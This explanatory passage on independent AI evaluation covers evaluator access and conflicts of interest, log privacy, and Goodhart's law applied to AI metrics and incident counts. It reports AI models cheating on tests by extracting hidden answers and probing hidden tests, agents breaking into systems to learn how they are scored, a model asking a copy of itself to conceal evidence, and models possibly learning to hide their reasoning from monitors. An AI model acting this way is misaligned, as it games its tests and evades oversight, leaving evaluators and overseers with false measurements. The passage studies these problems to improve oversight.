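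Evaluators also have to keep what they learn secure. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes the six levels into which METR sorts information, from public information to information that only a small internal group can see. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But when a developer shares its most valuable information with several small organisations, that information must be protected in more places.

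The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, a description of how OpenAI rewarded agents for working together might help a competitor build better agents, and it might also explain why 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack. OpenAI could remove this description from a report under a general rule that protects trade secrets, but would have to publish it under one that favours disclosure.

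One solution is to let a trusted outsider read the full text and judge the redactions. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the complete version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed, among other things, the general scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on the draft of an internal review, Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version of another report. Readers still cannot see the missing text, but they have a second opinion on whether the company was entitled to remove it.

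### Who chooses and pays the evaluator?

An outside evaluation is worth less if the evaluator depends on the company. In mid-September, Anthropic announced its first embedded partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture. The evaluators come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Another part of Accenture works with Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses, and NPR found no mention of this possible conflict in either company's press release. Nothing suggests that this relationship has influenced Faculty's work, but Accenture could lose business if Faculty published something damaging. An auditor of financial accounts would normally have to disclose such a relationship or avoid it.

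The news site The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but a company has commercial as well as scientific reasons to please a possible buyer.

METR does not take payment from AI companies for its assessments. In August 2026, it said it had raised commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, so it does not need their money. But it needs access to unreleased models, and it uses large amounts of computing for which it does not pay full price. METR acknowledges that both give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

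This incentive has influenced METR's work. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR says it offered companies a "silent exit" from the pilot, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing these concessions. But METR has independent funding, and an evaluator that depends on fees from developers would probably concede more.

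Financial conflict-of-interest rules can remove only some of these pressures. Apollo Research bars employees from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. This guards against personal gain, but Apollo still needs companies to invite it back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside.

The imbalance also affects how much time evaluators get. SecureBio disclosed under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the public release, and that it received four. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time it had.

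More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. But without a law, a developer that dislikes these conditions can choose an evaluator that does not insist on them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, therefore wants legislation to require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be. Requiring developers to pay a fee into a common fund and having a public body appoint the evaluators would also stop developers from choosing their own, but it would not solve the shortage of qualified evaluators.

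### Turning access into evidence

An evaluator with full access and no conflict of interest may still produce nothing useful. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence in its title. If Larkfield gave an evaluator a million transcripts and no particular question, she might spend four months reading and be able to conclude only that she had seen nothing alarming.

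Apollo Research starts with a claim, decides which records could support or refute it, and then asks for those records. Its first report on OpenAI will cover the claim that training did not reward subversion, and its second will cover the other three claims. Testing the finished model is not enough to check the claim about training, so Apollo wants outsiders to examine intermediate checkpoints, the model's attempts during training, the tasks and rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

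This method shows where evaluators lacked access. If OpenAI withheld the rewards from part of a training run, Apollo could say that it could not assess the claim about training for that part. OpenAI itself advises evaluators to state which claim their set-up was designed to test. The weakness is that the developer has to agree to the claims, and evaluators can test those claims rigorously and ignore everything else.

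In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own view, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI have so far been too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence, much as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible. Companies could then learn from one another's safety work, which they find hard to share privately for legal and commercial reasons. Scientists with no stake in faster development could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

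Readers who can examine the evidence depend less on the motives of whoever collected it, which answers part of the worry about independence. The Hugging Face investigation comes fairly close to what Cotra wants. METR and Redwood published a long account of their methods, but not their prompts or code. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, but that they had drafted and redacted the report partly with the fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents.

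Readers who cannot see the evidence at least need to know how thorough an assessment was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and depend heavily on what the company tells them. At higher levels, they see more internal information, examine the whole company and rely less on its word. The highest level requires continuous checks that would still work if the company were trying to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

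Apollo's work at OpenAI has some features of a higher level, such as access to unreleased models and training records. But the work covers agreed questions over a fixed period, and OpenAI selects the employees, so Apollo could not reliably expose a company that wanted to mislead it. Readers would understand this more clearly from a published level than from phrases such as "deep access", which OpenAI uses for its November agreements.

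### The people in the logs

Like developers and evaluators, users have an interest in these records, because logs of a model's use contain their conversations. Users normally cannot choose who reads those conversations and may lose control over deleting them.

In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement, and they wanted evidence of how ChatGPT had used their articles. OpenAI normally erased conversations within 30 days of users deleting them. Under the order, it had to keep them, including those that had nothing to do with news. The order did not affect some business customers, such as those using ChatGPT Enterprise.

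OpenAI objected that having to preserve users' conversations forced it to break its privacy commitments to millions of people who had no part in the lawsuit. The publishers' concern was also reasonable, because nobody could have established what was in the conversations once they were deleted. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended in late September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Removing names helps, but a user who has described her illness, job and town may still be recognisable.

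When a random sample of conversations is enough, investigators do not need to see every user's conversations, and the company can delete the others on schedule. However, it may then delete the only record of a rare incident.

Anthropic excludes customer data from METR's access, which protects customers' privacy but prevents METR from independently checking how customers misuse the company's models. Privacy and outside checking conflict less over records of a developer's own agents. The transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, for example, came from a hacking test, so they probably contained few private conversations. A regulator could require developers to keep such transcripts for a year without making them keep customers' chats any longer.

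## What happens when a measure becomes a target, and what guards against it?

Once regulators, investors and evaluators act on a developer's figures, the developer gains from better figures even if the work behind them hasn't improved. Such figures then tend to lose their value as measures, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Marilyn Strathern gave the popular version in a 1997 article on audit in British universities, writing that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

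### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people often treat as one. Each involves a goal and a proxy for it.

The regressional variant comes from chance. Suppose Larkfield tests twenty checkpoints on how often they refuse criminal requests. The average score is 80 per cent, and Larkfield releases the checkpoint that scored 90. If half the variance in scores is due to luck, such as which requests happened to be in the test, the released checkpoint's true rate is probably about 85 per cent. This can happen without any cheating, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that it occurs with every inexact proxy. Larkfield can at least correct the figure by testing the chosen checkpoint again with new requests.

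In the extremal variant, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not beyond it. Developers often train a scoring model on people's ratings of answers, then use it in reinforcement learning. Suppose the raters saw answers with up to five citations, and the ones with more citations really were better. The language model may learn to give forty citations, most of them irrelevant, because the scoring model keeps giving higher scores for more citations, even in answers unlike any the raters saw. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the relationship between the proxy and the goal can change sharply.

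The causal variant occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a scoring model may learn to reward length. The language model then writes longer answers that are no more informative. Unlike the citations, extra length doesn't help even in small amounts.

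In the adversarial variant, someone with a different goal manipulates the proxy. For example, an agent might change the code that scores its work instead of doing the work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that its experiments were unlikely to capture this variant, because the models it used were not powerful enough for such strategies. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to find out how their scorer worked were clearly powerful enough.

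The harm from targeting a measure depends partly on how large the measure's errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors cause only a weak effect, and a higher score still means a better result on average. If very large errors are common enough, the models with the highest scores can be worse than those with merely good scores. Cheating can produce errors this large, because a model that finds a loophole may go from failing a hard task to getting a perfect score.

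Both a company and its model can distort the same measure. The company wants a figure that satisfies its regulator or investors, and it can change what it counts, when it tests and what it logs. The model has been trained to raise a score, and it can change only its own answers and actions, though these may include tampering with the test. A fine may deter the company, but the model responds to whatever its training rewarded. A company that advertises its test scores or reports few incidents also benefits when its model cheats on tests or hides incidents undetected, so it does not gain from looking closely.

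### Targets in the English health service

The evidence on how hospitals respond to targets is better than the evidence on how AI companies do. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) studied the National Health Service in England. In 2001, the government began giving each health organisation there a yearly star rating, which combined about 50 kinds of target into one score. The government published the ratings, and managers of poorly rated organisations risked losing their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not use star ratings, so Bevan and Hood could compare them with England.

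Reported performance in England improved sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, England reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10 per cent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. Ambulance services had had a target since 1996 of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. After the target began to count towards star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent within a year, which suggests that the sanction mattered more than the target itself.

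Some of the improvement came from gaming the targets. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes, which left a spike just below the limit. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96 per cent of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said they had been. Patients may have misjudged how long they waited, so false reporting may not explain the whole gap.

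The two kinds of gaming, with ambulance times and with eye appointments, would require different checks at an AI company. The corrected ambulance times were false, so a tamper-evident log or a second record could expose them. The eye appointment entries were true, because the hospital did see the new patients on time. An auditor could verify every line of Larkfield's log and still miss this second kind of gaming, for example if Larkfield moved staff from watching its internal agents to preparing for the tests that a regulator counts.

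Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the data. In the studies they cite, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations had gamed a target. They wanted to make the system harder to game, and doubted that alternatives to targets would work better.

### Counting code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

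The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By the company's own measure, output was 2.31 times as high. Developers could most easily game such a target by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Output changed little when the company announced the target, but it rose when each developer started using AI and kept rising with use. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

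The developers therefore seem to have met the target honestly, but the count did not capture changes in code review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review filled much of the gap. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but reversals are a poor guide to undiscovered defects. At an AI developer, human review also guards against misbehaving agents, so the same decline would matter more there.

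A count can grow faster than useful output even when nobody has made it a target. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 per cent, but raised the number of projects by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. More new apps appeared in online stores, yet total use of new apps did not rise, either because many of them were poor or because users take time to find them.

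Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people, who still have to review the code and launch the product. A company with the same results could truthfully say that AI had nearly tripled its output or raised it by less than a third, depending on what it counted. Someone who wants to know how much AI has sped up a company's research should ask for a measure from late in the process.

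### A model that cheats on its test

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests.

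The result depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting the model's shortcuts as failures understates its ability if it could have solved some of those tasks without them. Counting them as successes gives it credit for exploiting loopholes that may not exist in real work. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other test results, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication,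 though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

Suppose Larkfield had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 48 hours. With these results, it could decide whether the promise applied by choosing a scoring rule after the test, without altering the logs. It should therefore fix the rule beforehand and publish the rate of cheating next to the score. METR thinks that this rate can depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks as well as on the model.

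### When a falling incident count is bad news

The number of incidents a company reports is the number that happened multiplied by the share it caught. Suppose Larkfield's agents seriously misbehave 200 times in a year and its monitors catch 40 per cent of the cases, so it reports 80. The next year there are 300 cases, but the monitors catch only 20 per cent, so Larkfield reports 60. The count has fallen by a quarter while misbehaviour has risen by half. Larkfield may have reported honestly but given its reviewers other work, started using agents that the monitors don't cover, or trained a model that hides its actions better.

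METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. METR could become more worried if later models appeared to misbehave much less, since those models might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. This is awkward for developers, because a model that had really improved would produce the same low count of incidents as one that had learned to hide them.

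A developer can avoid this problem by measuring its detection rate separately. Larkfield could insert 50 staged incidents into its transcripts without telling the people who run the monitors. If the monitors caught ten, the detection rate would be about 20 per cent, and Larkfield could estimate that its 60 reported incidents came from a true total of about 300. With only 50 staged cases, however, the rate could plausibly be from 11 to 33 per cent, so the total could be between 180 and 540. Staged incidents also cover only the misbehaviour that staff can imagine, so Larkfield would still need to read a random sample of the transcripts its monitors had not flagged.

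### Paired measures and hidden tests

Reporting the detection rate beside the incident count pairs a measure with one that moves the other way. If Larkfield cut its monitoring, its incident count would improve but its detection rate would worsen. He et al. would similarly set targets for the coverage and depth of code review as well as for output.

The second measure often takes more work. Software can easily count merged code, but an expert has to spend time judging how carefully somebody reviewed it. People can also meet both targets without doing what either was meant to encourage. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment. A target for human review alone would have given them a reason to approve more this way.

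Undisclosed or rotating tests make it harder for a developer to prepare for the exact questions. Bevan and Hood suggest that an assessor explain the procedure in advance and publish the details only afterwards. They compare this with speed cameras, since drivers may know where the cameras are but not which are switched on. Somebody has to keep writing new tests, and scores become harder to compare from year to year, as they do with fresh texts for log-perplexity. Repeating some old questions makes the scores easier to compare.

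Keeping a test secret guards better against gaming by the company than by the model. GPT-5.6 Sol found hidden material during a test, so testers have to secure the software as well as the questions. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging the test's quality, at least until the tester retires it.

### When do random audits deter?

An auditor who cannot check every figure can choose some at random. Suppose a company cares only about money and keeps whatever it gained by misreporting, even if an auditor catches it. Misreporting then doesn't pay if:

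penalty > gain ÷ (chance of an audit × chance that the audit detects it)

To deter misreporting when the chance of an audit is 10 per cent, the penalty must exceed ten times the gain if audits always detect misreporting, and twenty times the gain if they detect half of it. The table gives the multiples for other cases.

| Chance of an audit | Audits always detect it | Audits detect half |
|---|---|---|
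| 10% | 10 times the gain | 20 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 100% | Equal to the gain | 2 times |

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would therefore deter only gains below $100,000 at the first of these rates, or below $50,000 if audits detected half. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum is $600 million, which would deter gains of up to $60 million, or $30 million if audits detected half. Illinois's yearly audits will raise the chance of an audit to 100 per cent, so the largest gain that penalties can deter there will depend mainly on how much the auditors detect.

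Damage to a company's reputation adds to the penalty, but a manager who expects to leave before the audit may ignore the penalty. The formula also implies that doubling the detection rate deters as much as doubling the number of audits. A regulator with a fixed budget might do better with a few thorough audits than with many quick ones.

Audits fail when the records are accurate but the behaviour they record doesn't serve the target's purpose, as with the eye appointments. The chance of detection is then close to zero, so no realistic penalty is large enough to deter the behaviour. Large penalties can also punish honest mistakes. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 English health organisations and found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three.

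### Two thresholds and regular revision

Casper and colleagues' separate thresholds for cost and compute could catch a developer that kept one low by raising the other. But auditors must then examine wages and contracts as well as chips, and some expensive but harmless projects will exceed the cost threshold.

A company that owns its chips can also choose what to charge itself for them. Ten million GPU-hours cost $30 million at $3 per GPU-hour, but $15 million at $1.50. Falling chip prices also weaken a cost threshold, because the same amount of computing costs less. A developer that builds on free models could stay below both thresholds, because the researchers would exempt most open resources from the count.

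Scheduled revision lets a regulator correct outdated thresholds and close loopholes without waiting for a scandal. But developers have to keep up with changing rules, and somebody has to recalculate old figures before comparing them with new ones.

Revision can encourage developers to hold back improvements if the regulator bases next year's target on this year's result. Soviet factories faced this problem, and Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's remark that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". If Larkfield had to cut its incident rate by a tenth every year, it would have a reason to save some easy improvements for later. A uniform limit for all developers would avoid this, but companies already well below it could let their performance slip. Bevan and Hood note that attempts to fix either problem tend to make the other worse.

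### Making honesty pay

In 2000, St George's, a London hospital, twice reported its own failures after poor results in heart and lung transplants, and it suspended the operations. The government then withdrew its status as a transplant centre. Bevan and Hood fear that organisations like this one will learn from strict targets that honesty harms them. A regulator could reduce this risk by lowering the penalty for violations that a company reports itself, and by not penalising a high incident count when the company has broken no rule.

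The audit calculation can also be used to set the discount for self-reporting. If the penalty is $100 million and a company has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, hiding a violation has an expected cost of $5 million. The company will report the violation only if the reduced penalty is below $5 million. But if it is far below that, the violation itself may become profitable. Companies might also confess to minor violations to suggest that they have nothing worse to hide.

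Paying for reports directly would be riskier. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect it. If Larkfield gave staff a bonus for each incident they reported, it might get hundreds of reports of trivial incidents, or of incidents that somebody had provoked. It would do better to reward teams whose reports matched the findings of a later random audit.

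### Keeping the monitor out of training

If a grader in reinforcement learning lowered the score whenever an agent's written reasoning looked suspicious, the agent could avoid the penalty by behaving better or by no longer writing about its bad behaviour. The grader would reward both equally, which is why OpenAI avoids training its models against their written reasoning. A developer follows this rule by giving its graders the agent's actions and results but not its written reasoning.

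A grader that doesn't see the model's reasoning may miss cheating that the reasoning would have revealed. If the grader had seen the plan of the OpenAI agent that copied software instead of recreating it, it might have withheld the high score, but it would also have taught the model to keep such plans out of its reasoning.

Engineers can bring the pressure back without meaning to. If they read the monitor's reports and drop every checkpoint with alarming reasoning, they select for models whose reasoning looks innocent, even though no grader saw that reasoning. An outsider can't rule this out by testing the finished model. METR says that checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. A training log could help if it listed what each grader received and why engineers dropped each checkpoint.

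### The case for fewer measures

Critics can object that these safeguards raise costs and blur responsibility. A developer that reports fourteen measures can nearly always point to one that has improved, and each of its managers can blame a bad figure on another department. The English health service had about 50 kinds of target, two national audit bodies and nearly 20 other regulators and assessors, yet nobody systematically checked the data behind the ratings. At the software company, one executive set a single target with a clear deadline, and everyone could see whether the engineers had met it.

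But a single figure can hide serious problems. Bevan and Hood observe that a hospital with the top rating of three stars could contain a scandalously poor clinical service. They also cite a distinction between "dials", which are indicators that give a reading, and "tin openers", which only show where to investigate. Larkfield could choose two or three dials, attach consequences to them and make one person accountable for each. It could use the remaining measures as tin openers, with no bonus or penalty attached. Staff would have less reason to manipulate those, although anyone who expected an investigation to go badly would still want to avoid triggering one.
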